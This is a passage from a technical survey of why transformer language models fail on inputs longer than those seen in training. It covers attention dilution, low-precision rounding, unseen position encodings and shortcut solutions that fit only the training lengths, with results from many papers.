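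The gains are statistically significant from 64 items upward, but they never exceed four percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero would eliminate dilution by making the head attend only to the top-scoring item, but Veličković and colleagues warn that this would lower accuracy, because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score. Drawing more items from the same range also puts the largest ones closer together, which makes them harder to rank however sharp the softmax is. Some of the decline in this experiment therefore comes from failing to identify the maximum, rather than from dilution.

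The method worked better when the model was trained with it. Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on CLRS-Text, a benchmark on which models carry out thirty algorithms in text, using adaptive temperature in every head during both training and testing. It beat ordinary softmax on nearly all of the algorithms, with exceptions including Heapsort and Bubble Sort. Adding it only at test time had not worked well. A number in this benchmark often spans several tokens, so a head that focuses on just one of them can miss part of the number. The researchers describe the method as ad hoc and point out that their theorem still applies to it.

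### Scores that grow with log n

Since the margin a head needs grows with the logarithm of the input length, another remedy is to multiply the scores by log n. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, arrived at this by experiment. He trained a language model with 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens and let it learn a separate multiplier for each context length. The learned multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. His Scalable-Softmax builds in that curve, with a constant c that each head learns:

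weight on token j = n^(c·sⱼ) / (n^(c·s₁) + … + n^(c·sₙ))

With this change, a fixed margin can be enough at every length. For example, if c is 0.5, a token with a margin of 3 over all the others gets 0.73 of the weight among 4 tokens, 0.91 among 100 and 0.99 among 10,000. With a margin of 1.5, its share falls to 0.24 among 100 and 0.09 among 10,000. The threshold between these outcomes is a margin of 1/c, which is 2 here. If a head gives the wrong token the highest score, scaling doesn't correct the error and puts more weight on that token.

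In Nakanishi's tests, models with Scalable-Softmax kept a low prediction error up to about ten times the training length, and they could still retrieve a planted fact fairly accurately at that length. Ordinary softmax did much worse on long inputs. However, before testing, Nakanishi changed a constant in every model's rotary encodings to prepare the models for longer inputs, without retraining them. The ordinary model lost accuracy even on short inputs after this change, so part of its deficit comes from the altered position encodings.

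Theory also supports the logarithm, at least in simple settings. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025), Chen, Lin and colleagues analyzed a simplified model in which all the token vectors end up pointing the same way if the multiplier is too small, and each token attends only to itself if it is too large. The boundary lies at log n. They offer this result as a justification for the score scaling in the Qwen language models and in YaRN, a method for extending a model's context. *TabICLv2* (2026) uses this type of scaling in a model for tables of data.

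*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) notes that other analyses have the multiplier grow with the square root of log n. They assume that the scores follow a bell curve instead of staying within fixed bounds. The range of n draws from a bell curve already grows with the square root of log n, so the multiplier can grow more slowly. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025), which assumes bell-curve scores, reports success at 16 times the training length or more without further training.

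Real attention heads may not all follow the same rule. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) repeated Nakanishi's experiment with separate multipliers for each head. The heads learned very different curves, and a plain logarithm fitted many of them poorly.

### Attention with exact zeros

Vasylenko and colleagues went further and replaced softmax with entmax, a function that can give a token exactly zero weight. In the version they used,

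weight on token j = (sⱼ/2 − τ)², or zero if sⱼ/2 is below τ

where the threshold τ takes whatever value makes the weights add up to 1. For scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0, τ is 0.5. The first token gets a weight of 1 and the rest get nothing, and the result is the same with 100 tokens or a million. Their full method, ASEntmax, also multiplies the scores by a learned function of log n and of the input.

The small models were trained on sequences of 64 tokens, and an answer counted as correct only if every token was right. The last two rows of the table come from language models with 420 million parameters that were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and had to find a short item hidden in a long text.

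| Task, and length relative to training | Softmax | Scalable-Softmax | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of paired items, 256× | 80.2% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Recall of paired items, 1,024× | 3.0% | 26.7% | 95.3% |
| Copying, 64× | 85.5% | 95.8% | 86.6% |
| Reversing, 4× | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Sorting, 2× | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Sorting, 4× | 0% | 0% | 79.7% |
| Sorting, 8× | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden item, simple version, 8× | 0.8% | 75.2% | 97.4% |
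| Hidden item, harder version, 4× | 0% | 14.8% | 25.4% |

The recall results are the best evidence that dilution causes real failures, because changing only how scores become weights raised accuracy from 3% to 95% at about 65,000 tokens. The results also suggest that dilution can be slow, since ordinary softmax was still right four times out of five at 256 times the training length.

Sorting is harder to interpret. Doubling the length adds only 0.69 to the margin a head needs, which seems too little to take a model from perfect to useless. But a sorted list of 128 items counts as wrong if a single item is out of place, and a model that gets each item right 95% of the time would produce a perfect list only about once in 700 attempts. ASEntmax, which can ignore irrelevant tokens entirely, succeeded at twice the training length, which suggests that dilution contributed. But it failed completely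 at eight times the training length, which suggests another cause as well. Some of the softmax models that Gatmiry and colleagues trained on lists of 16 sorted longer lists almost without error, so using softmax doesn't rule this out.

All the models in the table used an unusual positional scheme, with ALiBi in half of the heads and no positional encoding in the other half. Of the schemes Vasylenko and colleagues tried, this one worked best for every kind of attention, including softmax, so the columns are comparable. But the table gives little evidence of how a model with rotary encodings would do.

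Another way to get weights of zero is to apply softmax only to the k tokens with the highest scores. This limits how many tokens share the attention, but a fixed k can still fail on longer inputs. With k = 32, recall fell from 99.9% at twice the training length to 6.2% at four times. Dispersion can also return, because many such systems first use softmax to merge the scores of several heads, and *DashAttention* (2026) proves that this step disperses.

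Sharper attention isn't always better. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge whether every number in a sequence was positive. The models worked on sequences much longer than those in training, but a single unusually large number, such as 70, received almost all the attention weight and determined the answer.

### When rounding erases a count

Rounding can destroy information even when every token has the correct attention weight. Suppose a head attends evenly to n letters, with a value of 1 for each a and 0 for each b. It returns k/n, where k is the number of a's, so changing one b to an a raises the result by 1/n. The bfloat16 numbers just above one half are 1/256 apart, and those just below it are 1/512 apart. After a few hundred letters, the results for neighboring counts therefore begin to round to the same number. With 10,000 letters, the result rounds to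 0.5 for every k from 4,991 to 5,019, and later layers cannot use it to determine which letter is in the majority.

The loss depends on how the network represents the count. If each b has the value −1 instead, the head returns the difference between the two counts divided by n. A lead of one letter among 10,001 gives about 0.0001. Floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced near zero, so bfloat16 can store this value and keep its sign. The lead can still be lost when the model next adds the result to the residual stream. If the same coordinate already holds a 1, the sum rounds back to 1.

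The additions inside attention would lose much more accuracy in bfloat16, but chip vendors' attention routines keep their running totals in float32. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, studied a routine that stores the totals in bfloat16. When they trained a small GPT-2 model with it, all six runs collapsed within 1,400 steps. Neither of the two runs with the core of the routine in float32 collapsed. The collapses were training failures, not errors on long inputs, but they show that it matters a lot where the rounding happens.

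Rounding can sometimes help by turning very small attention weights into zeros, which makes attention sharper. One theorem about training lengths relies on this effect.

### Long inputs that become indistinguishable

Barbero, Banino and colleagues combined dilution and rounding in one argument in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024). They compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. The longer a run of 1s is, the less an extra 1 changes each average. They proved that the final vectors of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as they grow, provided the positional encoding's influence fades with distance. They call this representational collapse. Once the difference is too small for the number format to store, the model must give both sequences the same answer, so it cannot count the 1s.

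The effect also appeared in Gemma 7B when it was asked how many ones were in a sequence. With a run of 1s, the difference between the two final vectors was close to the limit of machine precision after about 50 digits. With random digits, the difference also shrank, but more slowly. In a copying task, inserting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

The paper's best-known demonstration is weaker evidence for rounding. Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5, a much larger Google model, a run of 1s with a single 0 at the end and asked for the last digit. At a length of about 300, it began to answer 1. It did considerably better when the prompt hinted that the digit might not be a 1. A hint cannot restore a digit that rounding has erased, so the model probably still had access to the 0 but gave it too little weight. Barbero and colleagues also offer an explanation without rounding.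 A token near the start can influence the final vector through many later positions, while the last token has only its own position, so its information is easier to lose. Consistent with this, Gemini was better at reporting a 0 at the start.

Later work supports the role of softmax in the collapse. Vasylenko and colleagues ran a similar test with one extra token. The difference between the two vectors quickly approached zero with softmax but remained measurable up to 128,000 tokens with entmax. They built this example to show that entmax can prevent the collapse, so it doesn't show that trained models with entmax always will.

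### Rotary encodings in bfloat16

Rounding can also distort a model's information about position. With rotary encodings, the score between two tokens should depend only on the distance between them, so adding 16 to every position number should not change the scores. *When Precision Meets Position* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Meta's open model Llama 2 7B with texts of 4,096 tokens. Shifting the positions changed the attention weights in bfloat16 but not in float32.

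The standard software computes the rotations in float32 but rounds the rotated queries and keys to bfloat16 before multiplying them. The rounding errors depend on the actual angles, so they differ between positions 5 and 21 even when the distance to the other token is the same. Most of the discrepancy came from the scores of the first token in the text, and it grew as the length increased from 64 to 8,192 tokens. Pretraining made the discrepancy larger, as it was much smaller in the same network with random weights.

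A change in attention weights may not change a model's answers, so Wang and colleagues also tested performance. They trained a model for inputs of 128,000 tokens, packing several documents into each training sequence and preventing attention between them. In exact arithmetic, restarting the position numbers with each document should give the same results as continuing them across the sequence. But restarting them gave consistently better results on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval from long texts. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to rounding but say this needs more research. Their remedy, AnchorAttention, gives all the documents a shared first token at a fixed position.

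### Quantized models on long inputs

Operators often quantize language models, storing some of their numbers in 8 bits or fewer to save memory. If limited precision does more damage on longer inputs, quantized models should lose more accuracy as inputs grow. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, compared five models in bfloat16 with quantized versions on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Average accuracy fell by less than 1% with the two 8-bit methods and by 1.8% to 6.9% with the three 4-bit methods. With the 4-bit methods, losses on retrieval grew with input length.

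The averages hide large differences between models. On a multilingual retrieval test, one 4-bit method cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 59% but raised that of Qwen 2.5 72B by 0.6%. The number of bits alone cannot explain the gap between these models, which are nearly the same size.

Mekala and colleagues suggest that the losses on long inputs may come from accumulated rounding in the rotary encodings. This does not obviously explain their 4-bit results, because those methods store the model's learned parameters in 4 bits but still compute in 16, as the unquantized versions do. Rounding the parameters could instead shrink the margins between attention scores, which would do more harm as the number of competing tokens grows. They tested neither explanation.

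Quantizing the KV cache, the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens, is a more direct test because it rounds the numbers that attention reads. *High-accuracy Low-Bit KV-Cache Quantization via Local Distribution Restoration* (Dzikanyanga, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a one-bit cache lowered Llama 3.1 8B's RULER score from 84.2% to 47.8%. The paper attributes the drop to changes in the order of the most probable next tokens. Its method corrects those candidates at risky steps and raises the score to 83.2%.

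With slightly more bits, the loss can almost disappear. *D-Quant* (2026) stores the cache at an average of 2.26 bits per number. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 88.9% on RULER, against 89.7% in bfloat16, and it stayed close to bfloat16 from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most competing methods with similarly few bits did reasonably well on short inputs but deteriorated quickly on longer ones. At four bits, *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) reports at least 96.5% on a retrieval task at every length tested on an 8-billion-parameter model. Coarse rounding can cause failures that get worse with length, but well-designed formats avoid most of them with far fewer than 16 bits.

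Long answers are more vulnerable to rounding than long inputs, because once rounding changes one token, all the text after it may differ. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) finds that outputs in bfloat16 and float16 diverge this way even when the model always picks the most probable token. Repeated runs in a single format gave identical results, so the change of format caused the differences, though a different answer isn't necessarily worse.

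### Does precision ever bind?

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) argue in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that 16 bits are enough if a network uses them well. They construct softmax transformers that simulate any computer program, up to a chosen limit on its running time, by writing out intermediate steps. The residual stream holds only the values −1, 0 and 1. Position numbers are in binary, with one digit per coordinate, so a longer input needs more coordinates and layers but almost no extra precision. After each attention step, an MLP moves any value within 0.25 of −1, 0 or 1 back to exactly that number, which removes small errors before they add up.

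A network the size of GPT-3, with 96 layers, is deep enough for a construction that handles 65,536 tokens. The attention weights in bfloat16 would not become too small to store accurately until about 10³⁸ tokens, so the number of layers limits input length long before precision does.

An older construction by Merrill and Sabharwal, which Brösamle and Eckstein use for comparison, fails on short inputs at low precision. It represents position i by the vector (i, 1, −i, −1), scaled to a fixed length, and finds a position by picking the vector that matches best. As i grows, neighboring positions soon have nearly identical vectors. In bfloat16, position 7 matches position 6 better than it matches itself. The first such error comes at position 61 in float32 and at position 7,875 in 64-bit arithmetic. Both constructions do the same job, so where a transformer fails depends on its construction as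 well as the number format.

Trained networks probably lie somewhere between these extremes. The robust construction needs a score margin of about ln(96n) wherever a head looks something up, which is 12.9 for 4,000 tokens and 15.7 for 65,536. The average spread measured in Gemma 2B was 5.69 and the highest was 14.78, so at 4,000 tokens only its sharpest heads could meet the requirement. Ordinary training also doesn't require the network to keep its residual stream to three values or clean up errors after each attention step. But a model that works almost normally with a cache of 2.26 bits per number must tolerate a good deal of rounding.

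To test the effect of precision, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out each step of a standard search procedure. A six-layer model trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens did badly on long solutions within that limit, and switching from bfloat16 to float32 made no difference. An eight-layer model trained in bfloat16 on the same amount of data was almost perfect up to the limit.

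## View three: the model meets positions it never saw in training

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024), models trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits could not reliably add numbers with 11. One more digit per number moves tokens into positions that never occurred in training. Dilution can hardly be the reason for the failure, because the extra digit raises the score margin that a lookup needs by only about 0.09. In many of the wrong answers, the model had used a digit next to the correct one in the sum. On this view, the model can add two digits but fails to locate the right two.

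### What is new to each position code

With a learned absolute code, training adjusts a position's vector only when a training input reaches that position. If the longest training input has 40 tokens, the vector for position 41 either doesn't exist or still holds its random starting values. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) calls these codes inherently undefined outside the training range. In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) analyze a head that has to pick one of m earlier tokens, all at untrained positions. If only position can identify the right token, the head picks it with probability at most 1/m, because nothing it learned distinguishes the new vectors.

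Other codes avoid untrained vectors in different ways:

| Code | Source of position information | What is new on a longer input |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | One trained vector per position | Vectors that training never adjusted |
| Sinusoidal | A fixed formula for each position | Unfamiliar combinations of values |
| Rotary | Rotations that make scores depend on distance | Larger distances, and so new angles |
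| ALiBi | A score penalty proportional to distance | Larger penalties |
| T5 | A learned score adjustment for each distance, shared by all distances above a cap | More tokens that share the last adjustment |
| FIRE | A small network that converts relative distance into a score adjustment | Very little |
| NoPE | Only the ban on later positions | No code to extend |

FIRE divides the logarithm of the distance between two tokens by the logarithm of the later token's position, with some adjustable constants. The distance can't exceed the position, so the ratio stays between 0 and 1 at every length, and the small network that receives it rarely gets an unfamiliar input.

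Another approach changes the position numbers during training. Randomized encodings draw them from a range longer than any test input and keep them in order, so the four tokens of a short example might get positions 3, 17, 58 and 90. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) draws them from a continuous range instead of whole numbers. A related method, PoSE, cuts each training sequence in two and leaves a random gap in the numbering between the halves. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that randomized positions greatly improved FIRE, a relative position code, but made another, KerpleLog, much worse.

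### Giving matching digits the same label

Addition requires the model to line up digits of equal place value, and ordinary position numbers make this hard. Suppose both numbers have n digits and the model writes the answer from the ones digit upward. Just before it writes the ones digit of the answer, the ones digit of the first number is n + 2 tokens back, a distance that grows with the length of the problem.

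Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, solve this by giving digits of equal place value the same position label. Their example is 653 + 49 = 702. They pad the numbers with zeros and reverse the answer, which gives 653+049=2070:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
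| Coupled label | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

All three ones digits have label 8, all three tens digits have label 7, and all three hundreds digits have label 6. To write the next digit of the answer, the model needs the two digits whose label is one lower than the latest token's. After the 2, which has label 8, it needs the 5 and the 4, which have label 7. This rule is the same for numbers of any length.

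The model can also work out the carry from a single column. The ones digits are 3 and 9, and the model has just written a 2, so the column must have carried. In general, a column's two digits and its answer digit determine whether it carried. Cho and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with two heads can add this way, for numbers whose length is exponential in the size of its vectors.

The first label, 6 in this example, is chosen at random during training, so every label up to a set maximum gets some training. This maximum also limits how long a test input can be. Sean McLeish and colleagues developed a similar method, Abacus embeddings, at about the same time.

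### The addition record

Until 2023, the best reported results for addition were on numbers 1.0 to 1.5 times as long as those in training. Zhou, Alon and colleagues reached 2.5 times the training length by combining FIRE, randomized positions, reversed answers and index hints. Index hints are letters that mark matching digits, as in a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. Position coupling then went further. The table shows the longest numbers that models could add accurately.

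| Longest numbers in training | FIRE with index hints, best run | Position coupling, median run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 70 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 |
| 30 digits | 45 | 200 |
| 40 digits | 100 | 200 |

The coupled models might have gone beyond 200 digits, but their labels didn't allow longer inputs. When trained on up to 160 digits with a higher maximum length, they reached 500. They were also much smaller, with one layer instead of six.

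The difference between best and median runs matters because accuracy on longer inputs can vary widely from run to run. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All ten were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums ranged from near zero to near perfect. Changing the order of the data also had a large effect, although some starting weights gave good results with almost any order. Apart from two runs that failed almost completely, over 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. All ten models had the same position code, so it cannot explain why their accuracy differed.

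Cho and colleagues tested models with ordinary absolute positions that start from a random number. The random start trains every position vector that appears in the test inputs, but these models still generalized poorly on addition, as did models with no positional encoding. Coupling helps mainly because it marks which digits belong together.

Later results are mixed. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) reports 98% accuracy on 100-digit addition with a variant of ALiBi and written-out intermediate steps, but results on longer inputs again differ widely between seeds. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) finds that longer training improves length generalization on both addition and multiplication. In 2026, Brösamle and Eckstein still describe large extensions as difficult to achieve reliably, even with a carefully tuned position code. *Putting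 Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares nine position codes on sizes up to 256 after training on sizes up to 32, and scores each set-up by the best of its five seeds. The best score shows what a code makes possible, which may be very different from what a typical training run produces.

### A small adder that fails in stages

Even a model that has seen every possible column of digits can fail when the layout changes. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a one-layer transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056. These sums include all 100 pairs of digits a column can contain, both with and without an incoming carry, for 200 cases in all. A later failure therefore can't be due to a column case the model never saw.

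With a learned absolute position code, the model got 92% of the sums right. When Shintani padded each addend in the same sums to three digits, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. The new strings are three characters longer, so they use positions the model never saw in training. Familiar positions also have new roles; the third character, for example, had always been a plus sign and is now a digit.

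Shintani tried several other position codes, with five seeds each:

| Position code | Two-digit layout | Same sums, three-digit layout |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 92.0% | 0.08% |
| Coupled by place value | 79.9% | 0% |
| Symmetry-aware | 74.8% | 0% |
| Digit-aware | 42.9% | 0.02% |
| None | 9.4% | 0.06% |
| Learned absolute, trained on both layouts | 58.9% | 44.3% |

Only training on both layouts made much difference. Coupled labels raised the share of correct characters from 20% to 33% when the model was given the correct preceding characters, but the model got no complete answer right. This doesn't contradict Cho and colleagues, because Shintani tested simplified versions of the published codes, and the earlier coupled models had trained on numbers of many lengths. The row for no encoding is weak evidence about layout, because that model hardly learned the original task.

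Models trained on both layouts still failed on genuine three-digit sums, for a different reason. When two-digit numbers are added, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 if it doesn't. The models had learned to use this carry flag as the hundreds digit. For 241 + 320, the flag is 0, but the correct hundreds digit is 5. Extra training examples aimed at this error reversed the models' bias toward the flag, but the same number of repeated two-digit examples did not. After the targeted training, on sums with no carry into the hundreds, the top two digits of the answer were right 69% of the time, up from almost never, but the whole answer was right only 3% of the time.

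The next problem was combining the parts. The model often attached the wrong lower digits to the right upper ones. More training on the upper digits alone hardly helped. Training on the lower digits helped somewhat, and training on the lower digits together with the correct upper digits helped most. On sums with a carry into the hundreds, this combined training gave 70% accuracy, compared with 42% for a control trained on the same amount of other data. The ranking was the same for a two-layer model.

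By then, most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit. When the two-layer model got the top two digits right but the answer wrong, the tens digit was the only wrong one in 95–97% of cases. It tended to be too low when the tens column did not carry and too high when it did. Across ten seeds, examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on the hardest sums, those that carry into the thousands, from 66% to 82%.

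These models are tiny: the smaller has vectors of 16 numbers, and the larger has two layers and vectors of 32, whereas Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096. Larger models may not go through the same stages. Shintani also inferred the carry flag from the model's outputs, scores and attention without tracing the full circuit. Still, only the first of the four failures is about position. The carry flag was correct on every training example, so a better position code could not have revealed that it was wrong.

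### Predicting success from the code alone

Han and colleagues developed a way to predict which attention patterns will extend to longer inputs before anyone trains a model. They consider a single head whose scores depend only on position, and a task that specifies which earlier position each token must attend to. The test has three steps:

1. Fit the head's scores so that it attends correctly at every position up to the training length.
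2. Calculate the same head's scores for a longer input, without refitting.
3. Find the share of the new positions at which the highest score still falls on the required token.

With relative codes, the attention score depends only on distance, so if it has a single peak at distance c, the head looks back c tokens from every position that has that many before it. Attending to the previous token therefore works at any length, but copying the first half of a sequence into the second does not, because each token has to look back half the length of the sequence. That distance is 10 tokens at length 20 and 30 at length 60, so no single peak fits both.

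With learned absolute codes, by contrast, a head can keep attending to the first token, whose position vector was well trained, but it can't follow a target that moves into untrained positions. ALiBi's scores change linearly with distance, so the highest score is always on either the current token or the first one. A single ALiBi head therefore can't pick out the previous token.

Han and colleagues compared these predictions with the performance of small transformers trained on sequences of up to 20 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 80. Some results are below, with the prediction calculated at length 60.

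| Code and required token | Predicted share | Accuracy, one layer and one head | Accuracy, two layers and four heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary, five tokens back | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Rotary, previous token | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Rotary, copying | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Learned absolute, first token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Learned absolute, previous token | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| ALiBi, previous token | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
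| NoPE, first token | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

For the one-layer models, the prediction correctly separated the 6 combinations of code and task that generalized from the 29 that did not. The full experiment included 2,625 measurements across three model sizes. Predicted successes usually held at every size, but the last two rows here show the theory's main limit, which is that predicted failures are reliable only for the simplest models. A model with more layers and heads can use the content of tokens to find what it could not locate by position alone.

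The theory also doesn't cover addition or sorting, where the right token depends on content. And even when a position encoding allows a general solution, fitting the weights may not produce one. With sinusoidal positions, some weights make a head attend to the previous token at every length. But the weights that Han and colleagues fitted at length 20 were right at only 45% of the new positions at length 60, and 34% at length 128.

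### When each answer depends on few tokens

A broader theory, which does allow for content, concerns how many earlier tokens matter. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, consider tasks in which each prediction depends on k earlier tokens, and k stays the same as inputs grow. The remaining tokens are random filler. Their idealized attention head scores whole groups of k tokens instead of single ones. They prove that a head trained on short inputs also works on long ones under four main conditions:

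- Some head of this kind solves the task at every length, with average error of at most δ.
- Scores depend on the relative positions of the tokens in a group, so moving the whole group along the input changes nothing.
- The tokens that matter lie within a fixed distance of each other, at most a quarter of the training length.
- Short and long inputs place the relevant tokens in similar arrangements.

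Under these conditions, a longer input contains the same small patterns as a shorter one, with more filler around them. If the relevant group is equally likely to appear anywhere, a model trained at length L has an error of at most L²M³δ at test length M. This bound is zero for a perfect solution, where δ is zero. Otherwise, the guarantee is weak unless δ is extremely small. For training at length 50 and testing at length 500, the bound is about 300 billion times δ.

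Addition violates the third condition because matching digits get farther apart as numbers grow. Position coupling restores the condition by giving matching digits the same label. Golowich and colleagues prove that their result then applies to the labels instead of the original positions, which gives a theoretical reason for coupling's success.

They tested the role of k on a version of parity in which special markers show which bits to count. The models used rotary encodings with PoSE and trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. When training included up to 8 marked bits, accuracy was nearly perfect at 500 tokens. But accuracy dropped quickly when inputs had more marked bits than in training, even if the inputs were short. This fits the theory of C-RASP, which can handle parity only when the number of marked bits is capped.

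Ordinary coupling requires knowing the labels in advance, so Golowich and colleagues trained a model to predict the next label along with the next token. On a task of following chains of variable assignments through written steps, this model generalized well to about three times the training length. Models without coupled labels did much worse.

### Failures without new positions

Models can fail even when the test contains no unseen positions, which suggests that unseen positions don't cause all failures on longer inputs. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) kept every input at 256 tokens and trained eight-layer models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. Accuracy fell at other delays, although every position was familiar. Models with rotary encodings did worst and those with NoPE did best, at least among large models. Small NoPE models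 struggled to learn the task even at the training delays. The rotary result is especially hard to explain by new angles, because the models had already processed every distance that fits in 256 tokens, although they had never needed to copy across most of those distances.

Removing the position code (NoPE) helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Jerad and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 40 letters and recorded the length up to which they made no mistakes. NoPE models averaged 470 letters when checking whether the first letter was an a, compared with 147 for rotary models with the usual settings. When the task was to check the last letter, rotary models did better than NoPE models at six of the seven settings tested. NoPE models averaged only 93 letters when checking whether a string contained "ab", though they still beat the rotary models. Their errors on this task cannot come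 from untrained position vectors or unfamiliar rotation angles, because NoPE models have neither.

View three could still apply to NoPE models, because they can build their own position signal. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1/n at position n, and later layers can use that weight to track position. On longer inputs, the weight falls below any value it had in training. This may explain some NoPE failures, but it would apply equally to all models with the same architecture and training lengths. It does not explain why different random starting weights were enough to make some of Gatmiry and colleagues' NoPE sorting models succeed on longer lists and others fail.

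## View four: training finds a solution tied to the training lengths

The training loss measures errors only at the training lengths, so it does not directly favor a procedure that also works on longer inputs. Even when a network could represent such a procedure, training may produce a different one that fits the data equally well.

### Shortcuts to automata

An early version of this idea came from work on finite automata. A transformer could imitate an automaton step by step, but at one step per layer it would need 100 layers for 100 symbols. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that much shallower methods always exist. One method treats each symbol as a rule for turning an old state into a new one, and merges each pair of neighboring rules into a single rule. Repeating this covers 100 symbols in seven rounds. Some automata need even fewer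 layers. For parity, one attention head can measure how many 1s there are and an MLP can look up whether that count is odd.

To see whether training finds such shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to simulate 19 automata on random strings of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings of the same length. The models had seen at most a million strings, far too few for them to have memorized every possible case.

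Accuracy dropped sharply on longer strings, and it also dropped on strings of the training length with an unusual proportion of 1s. The counting shortcut explains both results. In a random string of 100 bits, the number of 1s exceeds 65 only about once in a thousand strings, so training gives the MLP few or no examples of higher counts. A random string of 200 bits has about 100 1s. When Liu and colleagues shifted the position numbers at random during training, so that no test position was new, the models did better on long strings but still made errors. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a fixed-size memory after each symbol, made no errors.

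### Flip-flop errors

Similar errors occur on a task with a single bit of memory. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) uses strings in which each instruction to write, ignore or read is followed by a bit. After "read", the model must repeat the bit that followed the latest "write". For "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read", the answer is 0. A two-layer transformer can represent this lookup exactly.

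The training strings had 512 symbols, and 80% of their instructions were "ignore". The models appeared to be perfect on new strings of this kind. Liu and colleagues then changed the mix of instructions but not the length:

- In sparse strings, 98% of the instructions were "ignore", so the latest "write" was often more than 50 instructions back. In training it had been about 10 back on average.
- In dense strings, only 10% were "ignore", so the right "write" was usually close but had many competitors.

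The study covered 10,625 transformers with different sizes, position codes and training settings. They made occasional errors on both kinds of string, and the number of errors varied a lot between random seeds and even between checkpoints of a single training run. LSTMs trained on a twentieth of the data made no errors in any of 100 runs. Penalizing spread-out attention cut the transformers' error rate by about a factor of ten, but only training on the rare kinds of string nearly eliminated errors.

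Diluted attention could explain the errors on sparse strings, but it poorly explains those on dense strings, where the target is nearby. Liu and colleagues also found models that attended sharply to the wrong "write", so sharper attention alone can't fix all the errors. Every string had the same length, so length itself didn't cause these errors. The test strings contained more of the patterns that were rare in training, and longer inputs can also contain more of them.

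### Two ways to sort

The sorting models of Gatmiry and colleagues show this effect, and their internal steps are partly understood. In most experiments, the input was a list of 16 different numbers between 1 and 256, followed by a separator. The model then had to write the numbers in increasing order, which means repeatedly finding the next larger number in the list. One attention layer is enough for this task at the training length, but the models had two, with one head each. A model is single-stage if it can sort without the second attention layer and two-stage if it needs that layer.

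A single-stage model seems to work like this:

1. Starting from the number just written, the head attends most strongly to the next larger number and more weakly to several numbers above it.
2. The head returns a blend of these candidates.
3. The MLPs and the output layer pick the right number out of the blend. They can do this even when the head has given another candidate more weight.

A two-stage model uses its first head to narrow the search for its second:

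1. The first head attends to numbers just above the current one. At typical gaps, the right number gets the most weight about 86% of the time.
2. The first MLP turns what the head found into a hint, which acts as a rough upper limit on the next number.
3. The second head gives high scores only to numbers between the current one and this limit. The right number gets the most weight about 99.5% of the time.

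Suppose the model has just written 40 and the remaining numbers include 43, 47 and 90. If the first head attends to 47, the second head only has to search between 40 and 47 to find 43, without comparing 43 with 90.

To test for the hint, Gatmiry and colleagues set the current number to 250 and forced the first head to attend to numbers they chose. The number the second head attended to most usually lay between 250 and the chosen number, and it rose as the chosen number rose, leveling off at around 300. This is good evidence that the hint exists, but it is still a hypothesis that the narrower search makes the second head more accurate.

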